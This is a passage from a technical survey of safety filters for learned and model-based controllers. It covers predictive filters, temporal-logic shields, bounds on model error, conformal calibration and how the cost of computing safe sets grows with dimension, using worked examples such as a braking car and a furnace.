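2. If no such plan exists, it searches for a shorter one, cutting the horizon by one step for each step since the last full-length plan. With an exact model, the unused part of that earlier plan is always a solution.
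3. When the horizon reaches zero, the machine is in the terminal set and a controller designed for that set takes over.

The algorithm needs the second step because Wabersich and Zeilinger require only that the machine remain within its constraints forever after reaching the terminal set, not that it be able to stay in the set. In one of their simulations, the terminal set contains slow movements of a pendulum within 30 degrees of hanging straight down, with the motor off. The pendulum can swing slightly out of this set but stays well within its permitted range. The weaker requirement makes terminal sets easier to design, but a full-length plan at one step no longer guarantees another at the next.

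The theorem for uncertain models guarantees that the system meets its constraints at all times with a chosen probability if a full-length plan exists at the start. The system must also be able to correct small deviations from a plan, and the bound on the model's error must be small enough and not change too sharply between nearby states. According to the paper, the exact limits "might be difficult to compute explicitly", so the theorem is more useful for guiding the design than for certifying a particular machine.

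The length of the planning horizon limits what the filter accepts. Hess and colleagues tested a filter that plans 30 steps of 0.05 seconds and requires the car to have stopped by the end. The brakes can slow the car by at most 7.5 m/s in those 1.5 seconds. For their car at 6 m/s, the filter behaves almost exactly like the least restrictive filter. But at 10 m/s it would find no acceptable plan, even with 100 metres of clear road and a stopping distance of only 10 metres.

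Model predictive shielding is a version that needs less computation because it simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan. It accepts an action if the backup policy would then bring the system safely into the terminal set. The choice of backup policy greatly affects how early the filter intervenes. If the backup is gentle braking at 2.5 m/s², a car at 20 m/s has to start slowing about 80 metres from the wall, twice the distance that full braking needs.

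The same idea gives a guarantee in places the robot has never seen. Hsu and colleagues consider a robot in an unmapped building. The robot treats unknown space as an obstacle, so it accepts an action only if it could still brake to a stop within the space it has already found to be empty. They prove that the robot never hits anything. The proof assumes that nothing else moves, that the robot knows its own position and dynamics exactly, and that its sensors never mark occupied space as free.

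### Shields for finite-state systems

Some safety rules depend on the order of events as well as on the current state. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced a way to turn such a rule into a filter, called a shield, for an agent that learns by trial and error. The method needs an abstract model of the environment that groups the possible situations into a finite number of states.

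Take a furnace whose temperature must never exceed 10 on a scale of whole numbers. Each step with the burner lit raises the temperature by 1 or 2, and once lit the burner must stay on for three steps. The abstract state has to record both the temperature and the number of steps for which the burner must still run. The usual algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment:

1. Start with all states that do not already break the rule.
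2. Delete every state in which each available action could lead to a rule violation or a deleted state.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete.

The algorithm deletes temperatures above 8 when one compulsory step remains, because that step could add 2, and temperatures above 6 when two remain. The shield therefore blocks lighting the burner at any temperature above 4. At 5, the temperature would not pass the limit until the third step, when it would be too late to switch the burner off.

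The algorithm always finishes because the number of states is finite. If the starting state remains at the end, a shield that permits only actions leading to remaining states enforces the rule for any learner. If the algorithm deletes the starting state, no controller can guarantee the rule in that model. The calculation closely resembles the one for the safety value function, except that each state is either safe or unsafe.

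*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* describes a shield that corrects the learner only when its chosen action would violate the rule. In its experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases shielding improved learning. The paper argues that some model of the environment is unavoidable whenever the permitted actions depend on the environment's state. The guarantee covers the real system only if the abstract model includes everything the real environment can do. For example, if a worn valve sometimes raises the furnace temperature by 3 in one step and the model omits this, the shield will still allow the burner to light at 4. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, says that shielding "ensures provable safety", but that proof has the same limit.

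Worst-case shields can block too much when the worst case is rare. A probabilistic shield uses a model with probabilities and blocks actions whose risk is too high. Suppose each burning step raises the furnace temperature by 1 or 2 with equal probability. Lighting the burner at 5 then breaks the limit only if all three steps add 2, a risk of 12.5 per cent. At 6 the risk is 50 per cent. A shield that tolerates a risk of 20 per cent would allow lighting the burner at 5 but block it at 6.

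Such a threshold applies to each decision separately, so the risk accumulates over many decisions. Ten separate ignitions at 5 would have about a 74 per cent chance of breaking the limit at least once. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) developed the approach in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, and *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) moves the calculation to run time. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable where occasional failures are tolerable, as with a robot vacuum cleaner. They are more doubtful about self-driving cars, because a rare but catastrophic event may hardly affect the overall probability.

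### What each filter needs

| Filter | What the engineer must know | Computed in advance | Computed at each step | If no safe action exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Dynamics, failure set, limits on disturbances | Value function for the whole state space | Value of the next state | Takes the action with the highest worst-case value |
| Control barrier function | Dynamics and a valid h | Proof that h is valid under actuator limits | Usually a small quadratic program | The program may have no solution |
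| Predictive filter | Dynamics, constraints, a terminal set and its controller | Terminal set and any tightened limits | A plan over the whole horizon | Follows the rest of the last plan, which may no longer be safe |
| Shield | Finite abstract model and a temporal-logic rule | Surviving states and their permitted actions | A look-up in a table | No action is permitted, so the designer must add a fallback |

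Each theorem assumes a safe start and a correct model, so the situations in the last column arise only when an assumption fails, for example when an unexpected disturbance pushes the system out of its safe set. The value function is still useful there because it can still rank the available actions. For the car at 30 metres and 20 m/s, it selects full braking, which also minimises the impact speed. At the same point, the barrier condition with α = 1 requires braking at 7.5 m/s², which is more than the car can achieve, so the quadratic program has no solution unless the engineer relaxes the condition.

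Predictive filters can use soft constraints in this situation, with an exact penalty as in MPC. The filter then always outputs an action, but Wabersich and colleagues warn that the system may not return to the safe set.

In their pendulum comparison, the predictive filter with a 20-step horizon had the largest safe set and stayed closest to the desired inputs among the practical filters. It also needed several orders of magnitude more computation while running. With a two-step horizon, it was the most intrusive filter they tested. The barrier filter had a smaller safe set than the reachability filter but removed the rapid switching. The comparison used one simple machine with a known model, so the results are more useful for illustrating the trade-offs than for ranking the methods.

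All four methods take the failure set as given. Hess and colleagues, who compare filters with industrial safety standards, stress that engineers must identify the hazards by other means. They add that certifying a safe set can take about as much effort as validating the controller the filter supervises.

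## What the theorems assume about the error of a learned model

The theorems on constrained planners and safety filters assume either an exact model or a bound on the model's error. Engineers who fit the model to data have to find that bound themselves.

Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 20 m/s, and a learned model puts its maximum braking at 6 m/s² when the true value is 5 m/s². The filter starts braking 33.3 metres from the wall instead of 40, and the car hits it at about 8 m/s. If the engineer knows that the model can be wrong by up to 1 m/s², the filter can assume 5 m/s² and start braking at 40 metres. If the engineer sets the error bound too low, at 0.5 m/s², the filter assumes 5.5 m/s² and the car still hits the wall at about 6 m/s.

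Some designs have no limit on the model's error. Wabersich and colleagues report that engineers commonly shrink the permitted ranges by a fixed factor and adjust that factor by hand until the system stays within the original limits. The only evidence for such a margin comes from the tests the engineers ran while tuning it.

### Fixed bounds and Lipschitz constants

Tube MPC and other robust methods need a bounded set that contains every possible model error w. For a linear model, s(t+1) = As + Ba, an engineer can build that set from the uncertainty in the coefficients. If the coefficients are wrong by ΔA and ΔB, and v is an outside disturbance, then

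w = ΔA·s + ΔB·a + v.

If ΔA is at most 0.05, ΔB at most 0.1 and v at most 0.2, while the state stays within ±10 and the action within ±3, the total error is at most 0.05 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 = 1. The tube in the earlier one-dimensional example could absorb an error of this size. The system then meets its constraints at every step forever, which is the strongest guarantee available. According to Schoellig and colleagues, engineers can calculate limits on ΔA and ΔB from finite data, but the calculation assumes that the true system is linear.

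For nonlinear systems, a common assumption is a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast a function can change. If e(z) is the model's error at a state and action z, and zᵢ is a combination that the engineer has tested, then

|e(z)| ≤ |e(zᵢ)| + K‖z − zᵢ‖.

Suppose the model's error is 0.2 m/s² in a braking test at 10 m/s, and the error changes by at most K = 0.05 m/s² for each m/s of speed. At 20 m/s the error is then at most 0.2 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.7 m/s².

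The network's contribution to K is easy to bound. With common activation functions, a neural network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the largest factors by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector. But the error also depends on the real machine, and test data give only a lower limit on how sharply its behaviour can change, so they can refute an assumed bound but can't confirm it. For example, gentle braking tests will not reveal a sudden loss of grip when the wheels lock.

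### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function with a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z). The standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance from them. How fast it grows depends on the kernel, a function the engineer chooses to express how similar the unknown function's values at two inputs should be. A filter can then allow for every value in the band μ(z) ± βσ(z).

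Wabersich and colleagues warn that the usual choice of β gives the desired probability at each point separately, not for the whole function. If the errors at 100 widely spaced states were independent, a 95 per cent band would hold at all of them only 0.6 per cent of the time. If a band instead covers the whole function with 95 per cent probability, a robust filter that uses it keeps the system safe for ever with at least that probability. The risk does not build up over time, because a band that covers the whole function holds at every state the system visits.

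A band for the whole function requires an assumption about the function itself. With exact measurements, the standard result is

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ Bσ(z),

where B is an upper limit on the function's norm, a measure of how large and irregular it is by the standards of the kernel. (Noisy measurements need a larger multiplier that still depends on B.) For a kernel with k(z, z) = 1, a single bump of height 2 in the shape of the kernel has norm 2. Far from any data, μ is close to 0 and σ close to 1. An engineer who assumes B = 1 gets a band of ±1 there, and the bump lies outside it. No finite set of measurements can rule out such a bump in a gap between them. Wabersich and colleagues add that a strict β can be too conservative to use in practice.

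Schoellig and colleagues show the effect of wrong assumptions using the example of a car on unknown terrain, where one stretch of road has no height measurements. A related method predicts the missing stretch well when given the right periodic functions, but with the wrong functions or kernel settings, both methods can make wrong predictions with high confidence. They also note that these models predict only one step ahead. Planners commonly extend the predictions with approximations, some of which ignore correlations between successive errors, so an error band that is valid for one step may not be valid for a whole plan.

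### Disagreement within an ensemble

Engineers often train several copies of a neural network from different random starting weights and treat the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. This spread does not bound the error. Suppose five networks, all trained on dry roads, predict a braking deceleration between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s² on an icy road, where the true value is 2 m/s². Their predictions differ by at most 0.2 m/s², but each is wrong by about 3 m/s².

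Large disagreement among the networks is still a useful warning, but small disagreement shows only that they learned similar things from similar data. Schoellig and colleagues include ensembles among the methods for estimating the uncertainty of neural networks, and call reliable estimation a "non-trivial problem". An engineer can compare the spread of the networks' predictions with actual errors on held-out data, and conformal calibration uses that kind of comparison to provide a guarantee.

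### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a margin that fails with at most a chosen probability δ, without assuming anything about the shape of the function. For the car, the error could be how far it overshoots its predicted stopping point. The procedure has three steps:

1. The engineer fixes the model and measures its error in n held-out cases.
2. The engineer sorts the errors and takes the k-th smallest as the margin, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up.
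3. In use, the filter allows for an error of that size.

With 99 braking tests and δ = 5 per cent, the margin is the 95th smallest overshoot. The proof assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the tests, meaning that the order of the 100 cases does not affect their joint probability. The new overshoot is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it exceeds the margin is at most 5 per cent. With fewer than 19 tests, the required rank is larger than the number of tests, so no finite margin gives the guarantee.

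The method can also calibrate a filter directly. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses held-out unsafe actions to set a learned filter's threshold so that the filter accepts a new unsafe action with probability at most δ. This bound holds even if the underlying classifier is poor, but the filter then typically refuses more safe actions.

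The probability is an average over possible calibration sets. The margin computed from one set of 99 independent tests will typically cover between 93 and 97 per cent of new cases. The more serious assumption is exchangeability, which holds if all the cases come independently from one distribution and the engineer fixed the model before seeing them. The engineer cannot tell from the calibration data whether future cases will come from that distribution, so 99 tests on dry roads give no guarantee on ice.

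### How a controller changes its own test cases

Even when the environment stays the same, a controller can break exchangeability. Suppose engineers calibrate the car's model on ordinary driving, which includes few emergency stops. The filter brakes fully whenever the car gets too close to the wall, so it relies on the model most in the situations with the least calibration data. Enlarging the margin makes the filter intervene earlier and in different states, where the errors may differ again.

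Kushwaha and Biron (2026) point out in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* that when a filter is used with a policy that learns by trial and error, the calibration errors come from the policy that collected the data, while the errors in use come from a different policy that the filter itself has shaped. On some of the learned policies, they measured coverage far below the intended 95 per cent, which they trace to data in which the state almost entirely determined the actions.

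Suppose, for example, that braking at u m/s² for a tenth of a second reduces a car's speed v by 0.1u m/s, and that the driver in the data always brakes at u = 0.2v. The speed then falls by 2 per cent at each step. A model in which the car speeds up by 2 per cent at each step on its own and braking removes 0.2u fits these data perfectly, although its brakes are twice as strong as the real ones. At 10 m/s, full braking at 5 m/s² removes 0.5 m/s in a tenth of a second, but the model predicts a reduction of 0.8 m/s. Calibration on more data from the same driver would not reveal the error.

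Kushwaha and Biron instead test the complete system. They freeze the policy and filter, run fresh episodes and count those in which the system breaks a protected constraint. If at most 4 of 200 episodes are unsafe, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no more than 5 per cent. To choose a margin, they test several candidates in an order fixed beforehand, with new episodes for each. This method needs no assumption about the model's error, but the result applies only to the exact controller tested, under the test conditions.

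### How a planner selects errors

An error margin that is likely to hold for any one plan can also fail for some plans when a planner compares many. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) calibrate a planner that parks vehicles using camera images, with 1,000 recorded trajectories and a 5 per cent failure probability. For a tractor-trailer, the planner screens 640 candidates in each round of its search. Even if every candidate individually resembled the calibration cases, the expected number of margin failures would be 32 per round. Kim and colleagues say that their guarantee is "not simultaneous over all candidates examined by the planner".

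The search may also favour the 32 plans whose errors exceed the margin. Suppose all 640 plans are equally good, and the errors in their predicted costs are independent and follow the same normal distribution. A margin of 1.6 standard deviations covers the error for 95 per cent of the plans. But the planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and that prediction will typically be about three standard deviations too low, so the margin will almost always fail for the chosen plan. In practice, the effect depends on how much of the difference between the plans' predicted costs comes from prediction error.

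JEPA-Shield averages its candidate plans, giving more weight to those with low predicted costs, and then checks the averaged plan. Averaging may reduce the selection effect, but the theorem still requires the final plan to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, which came from recorded driving rather than the planner's search.

One possible remedy is to make the margin hold for all 640 candidates at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one margin fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. Each candidate would therefore get a failure probability of 5 per cent divided by 640, which requires at least 12,799 calibration cases. Even then, each randomly generated candidate would have to resemble the recorded driving.

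### Risk over many steps

Risk accumulates over time steps just as it does over a shield's decisions. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent over 250 steps and four constraints, each of the 1,000 checks can have a failure probability of at most 0.005 per cent under an equal split of the union bound. Conformal calibration then needs at least 19,999 cases, and with exactly that number the margin equals the largest error among them. With fewer cases, the margin is infinite. Kushwaha and Biron report that no finite margin existed at their calibration sizes for any of their six cart-and-pole and quadrotor tasks.

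Assuming independence helps little. Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, use the condition

p ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/N),

where p is the risk at each step and ε is the total risk over N steps. For a total risk of 5 per cent over 250 steps, this allows 0.0205 per cent per step, compared with 0.02 per cent from the union bound.

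Teuwen and colleagues also compared three data-driven filters for a simulated four-legged robot in a corridor. For all three to run over 20 steps, they needed 254 samples at a total risk of 90 per cent, 2,580 at 50 per cent and 108,430 at 10 per cent. According to the formula for their own method, about 880 samples are enough for the 10 per cent case, at 80 per cent confidence. This smaller number relies on disturbances having the same distribution in every state, but a learned model's errors usually vary from state to state.

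Calibrating on whole trajectories avoids dividing the risk by the number of steps. JEPA-Shield scores each recorded trajectory by its largest scaled error. One margin then covers the entire plan with 95 per cent probability, and calibration needs at least 19 trajectories instead of thousands of separate cases. But the theorem covers only a single plan carried out without replanning. In use, the vehicle replans every fifth of a second, and the margin can fail on each new plan.

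### Guarantees about the long-run average

Adaptive conformal methods do not assume exchangeability. They adjust the margin during use, according to how often it has failed so far. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply the rule

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + λ(δ − err(t)),

where δ is the target failure rate, δ(t) is the rate used to set the current margin and λ is the speed of adjustment. The term err(t) is 1 if the margin has just failed and 0 otherwise. Each failure lowers δ(t) and so widens the next margin. After enough failures the margin becomes infinite, and the filter switches to its backup policy.

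Over T steps, the average failure rate differs from the target by at most

(max{δ(1), 1 − δ(1)} + λ) / (λT).

This limit holds for any sequence of errors, including one caused by distribution shift. With a target and starting rate of 5 per cent and λ = 0.05, the failure rate over the first T steps can exceed the target by at most 20/T. The margin could therefore fail in up to 13 per cent of the first 250 steps (32 times) and up to 6 per cent of the first 2,000.

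Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee "soft" because even one failure may be unacceptable, as for a car near a wall. Their filter also measures error by comparing the value that a learned safety value function predicts for an action with the value the same function gives after the next observation. If the function consistently assigns safe values to a dangerous state, the two values can agree and the filter will record no error. The guarantee also doesn't cover the backup policy, which comes from the same learned function.

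### Two margins for latents

Safety filters that use world models usually check a latent state instead of the physical state. A safety certificate for the latent state applies to the real system only if two further margins are added.

One margin covers errors in the predicted motion of the latent. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, gave conditions under which a barrier function on the latent also protects the original system. Suppose the latent's true rate of change differs from the model's by at most γ, and the barrier φ changes by at most L per unit of movement in the latent. If the filter enforces dφ/dt ≥ −αφ in the model, then in reality

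dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lγ.

When φ reaches −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero and φ cannot fall any further. The margin for model error is therefore Lγ/α. With L = 1, γ = 0.5 and α = 2, it is 0.25.

The other margin covers information the encoder discards. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, call it the fiber defect, because a fiber is the set of states that share one latent. It is the largest amount by which the true safety function h can be lower at a reachable state than at a chosen reference state with the same latent.

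Suppose an encoder keeps the car's distance d from the wall but not its speed v, which can reach 25 m/s. Let h = d − v²/(2b), where b = 5 m/s² is the braking deceleration. At 50 m from the wall, h is 10 m at 20 m/s and −12.5 m at 25 m/s, so the defect is 22.5 m if the reference speed is 20 m/s.

If D is the largest defect for any reachable latent, and φ never exceeds h at the reference states, Mootz and colleagues prove that

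h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

for any system that starts with φ ≥ −Lγ/α. Because this lower limit is negative, it does not yet guarantee safety. The designer has to subtract both margins from φ and check that the filter can still enforce the stricter barrier.

A perfect latent model removes only the first margin. In one of the paper's examples, the state has two parts, x₁ and x₂. The encoder keeps only x₁, which moves exactly as the latent model predicts, while x₂ grows exponentially unless it starts at zero. The safety function is h = 1 − x₁ − ½x₂. When x₁ stays at zero, the system remains safe forever if x₂ starts at zero, but becomes unsafe after about three seconds if x₂ starts at 0.1 and grows as 0.1eᵗ. Both runs produce identical latents and actions, so a monitor that receives only these cannot tell the runs apart, and no valid certificate exists for this encoder.

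The same thing can happen with a cart that balances a pole on a track if the encoder keeps only the pole's motion. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with identical latent histories in which the carts left opposite ends of the track, after 1.8 and 9.0 seconds. If the discarded information has limited influence on safety, or if the hidden part of the state settles over time, the defect is finite and a certificate remains possible.

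Mootz and colleagues also trained small encoders for the cart, half of them with an extra training term that made the cart's position recoverable from the latent. With the extra term, the average latent-model error was slightly higher (1.29 compared with 0.96), but the median estimated defect was much lower (0.032 compared with 0.803, on a scale where h is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends). With α = 4, the estimated margins left some region where the theorem could certify safety for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra term, and for none of the 29 plain encoders tested. With α = 1, which makes the model-error margin four times as large, they left a region for only 3 of the 30 encoders with the extra term.

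Both margins depend on a worst case, and these estimates come from sampled states that may not include it. Calculating the margins also requires the true physical state, which these encoders received as input. Developers of image-based world models often have only recorded images and actions, so they may be unable to estimate either margin.

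## Computational evidence on how the cost of safe sets grows with dimension

Even with a correct dynamics model and a valid error bound, an engineer still has to compute the safe set. The exact calculation becomes impractical at about five or six state variables. Other methods can handle more variables, but they weaken the guarantee, find only part of the safe set, or apply to fewer systems.

### The size of a grid

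The safety value function measures how close the system will come to failure from a given state if it acts as safely as possible. The standard method stores this function at the points of a grid. With 100 points per variable, a car described by its distance and speed needs 10,000 points. Each further variable multiplies that number by 100, so four variables need 100 million points and six need 10¹², which take up 8 terabytes at eight bytes per point. Control engineers call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

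Computing time grows at least as fast, because the computer updates every cell in every round. The laptop that Wabersich and colleagues used for their pendulum processed about 20,000 cells a minute. At that speed, a six-variable problem would take more than 90 years. Halving the grid spacing in all six variables multiplies the work by 2⁷, or 128, because the time step must also be halved.

Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables, while Yin, So and colleagues (2025) put it at about five in *Safe Beyond the Horizon*. A car with a position, heading, speed and steering angle has five, and a drone that can tilt in any direction has at least twelve.

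Faster hardware has mostly helped engineers with problems below this limit. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) solves a three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds on one workstation graphics processor, with 51 points per variable. A four-variable problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable and 0.22 seconds with 51. A filter can therefore recompute its safe set while the machine is running, for example after measuring a change in the wind. But Weekly and Bayen say of the exponential growth that "we only move the constants". Their largest speed-up over an existing graphics-processor library was 17.5 times, whereas adding a fifth variable with 51 points would multiply the number of cells by 51.

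Grid solutions are approximations too. On the four-variable problem, Weekly and Bayen's default settings gave an unsafe set about 7 per cent smaller than the existing library's. Most of the difference came from how each program handled the edges of the grid and how much it smoothed the solution. With the same settings, the two agreed to within 0.6 per cent.

### Splitting the system or restricting the shape

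Some systems split into parts that can be solved separately. Suppose a drone must stay inside a rectangular room, and its motion along each of the three axes depends only on its position, speed and motor command for that axis. An engineer can then solve three two-variable problems, with 30,000 cells in total, instead of one six-variable problem with 10¹² cells. The result is exact only if the parts are independent. A limit on total thrust or a round pillar in the room would make the axes depend on each other.

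*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses a related shortcut for two aircraft, one chasing the other. The aircraft's positions and headings make six variables, but only the three that describe their relative position and heading matter. With 81 points per variable, this reduces the grid from about 280 billion cells to about 531,000.

For linear systems, engineers can describe the safe set as a polytope, a region with flat faces. Each round of the calculation finds the states for which some suitable action exists, which requires eliminating the action variables from a list of inequalities. The classical method pairs every upper limit on a variable with every lower limit, so eliminating one variable can turn 100 inequalities into 2,500. Eliminating a second can produce more than 1.5 million, although many will be redundant.

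Sum-of-squares programs suit systems with polynomial dynamics. They search for a polynomial barrier and prove each required inequality by writing a polynomial as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. For a polynomial of degree 6 in n variables, the search involves a matrix with (n+1)(n+2)(n+3)/6 rows, which is 84 rows for six variables, 560 for 13 and 12,341 for 40. The matrix grows much more slowly than a grid would, but fixing the degree limits the shapes the safe set can take, so the method may certify only a small part of the true set. Hsu and colleagues report that existing methods for constructing control barrier functions tend to work only for restricted classes of systems and scale poorly to complex robots.

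### Neural value functions

DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) replaces the grid with a neural network. The true value function satisfies an equation that relates its value at each state to its rates of change. Training picks random states and times, measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation (the residual), and adjusts the weights to reduce it. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the memory and training the network needs depend mainly on how complicated the value function is, and much less on the number of variables. For a drone with 13 variables, Givens and colleagues used a network with fewer than a million weights, whereas a grid with 100 points per variable would have 10²⁶ cells.

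In practice the residual never reaches zero everywhere. DeepReach's training penalises errors in both directions equally, but if the learned value is too high, the filter treats some unsafe states as safe. Givens and colleagues changed the training to push the residual below zero by a margin ε, so that errors tend to make the filter too cautious. They prove that the exact solution of the shifted equation never exceeds the true value and lies at most ετ below it, where τ is the time remaining. However, a trained network only approximates that solution.

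Every test run started from a state that was safe according to the exact solution, so an exact filter should have prevented all collisions. In the three-variable aircraft problem, against a simple pursuer, 4.6 per cent of runs with the DeepReach filter ended in a collision, compared with none for ConDR. In the six-variable version, against a stronger, learned pursuer, the rates were 9.8 per cent for DeepReach and 7.8 per cent for ConDR.

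The margin also partly protects against model error. When Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the other aircraft slower than the model assumed, the collision rate stayed level until the fractional speed error roughly equalled ε, and then rose. Larger margins made the learned set less accurate.

*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested neural methods on systems with up to 40 variables. One method, from *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025), adds training labels from a sampling-based planner. It did best by volume on the 40-variable system, where only 0.25 per cent of the states it classed as safe led to failure. But on 72 of 100 two-dimensional slices through the space, its boundary had the wrong number of curves, and on 9 it had no boundary. *Contract2Reach*'s own method had the wrong number on 27 slices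 and always produced a boundary, although 3 per cent of its "safe" states led to failure.

Measures of volume can miss such errors in high-dimensional spaces. A region that spans half the range of each of 40 variables fills about one-trillionth of the space, so a million random samples would almost certainly miss it, even if the machine spends all its time there. Lee and colleagues could check the boundaries only because this system has a partly analytic solution. They had no reference boundary for their 13-variable drone.

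Neural methods also usually assume that there is a formula for the safest action and the worst disturbance, as *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) notes. Such a formula is often available when the action enters the dynamics linearly, but usually not when the dynamics model is itself a neural network. Training may then require solving a separate optimisation problem at every sampled point.

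### Reinforcement learning and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning needs no such formula, because it can estimate the value function from simulated or recorded trajectories. To make training stable, most methods add a discount factor γ below 1, which gives less weight to the future:

V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))},

where g is the current margin. With γ = 1 this is the original equation without disturbances.

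For a car 30 metres from a wall at 20 m/s, which will end up 10 metres beyond it under full braking of 5 m/s², one-second steps give:

| Discount factor | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (metres) | +3.1 | −3.0 | −9.3 | −10 |

With γ = 0.8, the value is positive, so a filter would class a car that can no longer stay safe as safe. Shorter time steps need a factor closer to 1 because the factor applies at every step. With steps of 0.05 seconds, a factor of 0.99 compounds to about 0.82 per second.

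But a discount factor γ close to 1 allows training errors to build up. Under a standard bound that Lee and colleagues quote, the value of the resulting policy can be wrong by up to 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in a single update. That multiplier is 180 for γ = 0.9 and 19,800 for γ = 0.99. Lee and colleagues avoid discounting by solving for one time slice at a time, backwards from the end. They prove that the exact version of their method converges to the true value function as the steps shrink, but the proof does not cover the trained network's errors.

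### Computing only what the filter needs

Model predictive shielding simulates a backup policy from the next state, so it does not have to store the whole safe set. A 100-step check needs 100 model evaluations whether the state has six dimensions or 600. However, the filter rejects states that the backup policy cannot keep safe, even if another policy could. If the model has bounded errors, a single simulation is not enough, and the filter has to bound all the states the machine might reach.

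Yin and colleagues use a neural network to learn a barrier function and add it to a sampling-based planner, so that the planner accounts for safety beyond its horizon. They present this as trading exact recursive feasibility for a method that runs in real time and works with black-box dynamics.

Engineers can also calculate a cautious safe set directly from measurements. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (Choi, Strong and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded states, actions and rates of change. For each measurement, the method assumes the worst rate of change that a Lipschitz constant allows at a nearby state, then uses the measurement that gives the best result. If the Lipschitz constant is valid, the calculated set lies inside the true safe set. *Robust Direct Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Safe Set Computation under Measurement Noise* (Bajelani,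 Strong and colleagues, 2026) extends this guarantee to noisy measurements and outside disturbances, and tests the extended method on a two-variable system and a taxiing aircraft.

Both methods avoid fitting a dynamics model but still compute the value on a grid. The amount of data they need can also grow exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable's range is divided into tenths, covering every combination takes ten measurements for one variable and a million for six.

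### Checking a learned safe set

To check a network after training, Givens and colleagues measured the residual at 200,000 random combinations of state and time and found a bound δ that holds, with 99.9 per cent confidence, on 99 per cent of the domain. If δ held everywhere, the learned value could exceed the true one by at most δT, where T is the horizon. A filter could then correct for this error by treating every state with a learned value of δT or less as unsafe. For DeepReach the threshold is δ(T + 1), which is twice as high for the same δ because T is 1 in these tests.

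The table shows how much of the state space each method treats as unsafe after correction.

| State variables | Exact | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.6% | 11.6% | 9.7% |
| 6 | 7.4% | 12.9% | 9.4% |
| 9 | Unknown | 37.9% | 24.7% |
| 13 | Unknown | 12.4% | 7.1% |

For DeepReach in six variables, the correction unnecessarily blocks at least 5.5 per cent of the state space. Even then, the set has no formal certificate, as Givens and colleagues acknowledge, because δ may not hold on the remaining 1 per cent. With 13 variables, that 1 per cent could contain a region spanning almost 70 per cent of every variable's range.

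Formal verification covers every state but has so far handled much smaller problems. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) used a solver to search for any state and time at which the residual exceeds a limit. If the solver proves that none exists, the learned value function has a guaranteed error bound. In their example, which had two variables and a network with 16 neurons, certifying an error of at most 0.30 took 1,367 seconds. At 0.27, the solver found a counterexample in 22 seconds. After retraining the network, they certified that bound in 2,735 seconds. Their best bound, 0.243, took 5,537 seconds. They say that the solver limits the size of the network in practice, because more neurons and layers make the formulas more complex.

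Other verifiers calculate ranges instead of searching for counterexamples. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a tool that takes a set of states and calculates a set guaranteed to contain all their successors. The calculated set is larger than the true set of successors, and the excess can build up when the calculation is repeated over several steps. For example, if the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees at each step and the verifier encloses the result in an upright square, the area doubles every time and is 1,024 times too large after ten steps. Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes reduces the excess, but dividing each variable's range into ten pieces produces a million boxes in six dimensions.

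### State explosion in shields

The number of states in a shield's abstract model also grows exponentially. The furnace in the earlier example has eleven permitted temperatures, and its burner may have to stay lit for zero, one or two more steps, so the shield needs 33 states for one furnace and 33⁶, about 1.3 billion, for six. If the furnaces are independent, the engineer can build six separate shields with 198 states in total. But if they share a power supply that can light only three burners at once, separate shields can't enforce that limit without coordination.

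The safety rule also adds states, because the shield has to record which parts of the rule the system has already fulfilled. In the worst case, the number of states for a temporal-logic rule is doubly exponential in the rule's length. Compact data structures can store many states together when the states follow a regular pattern. Online shielding analyses only the situations the agent could reach soon, but the analysis has to finish before the agent's next decision.

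### A latent with 544 numbers

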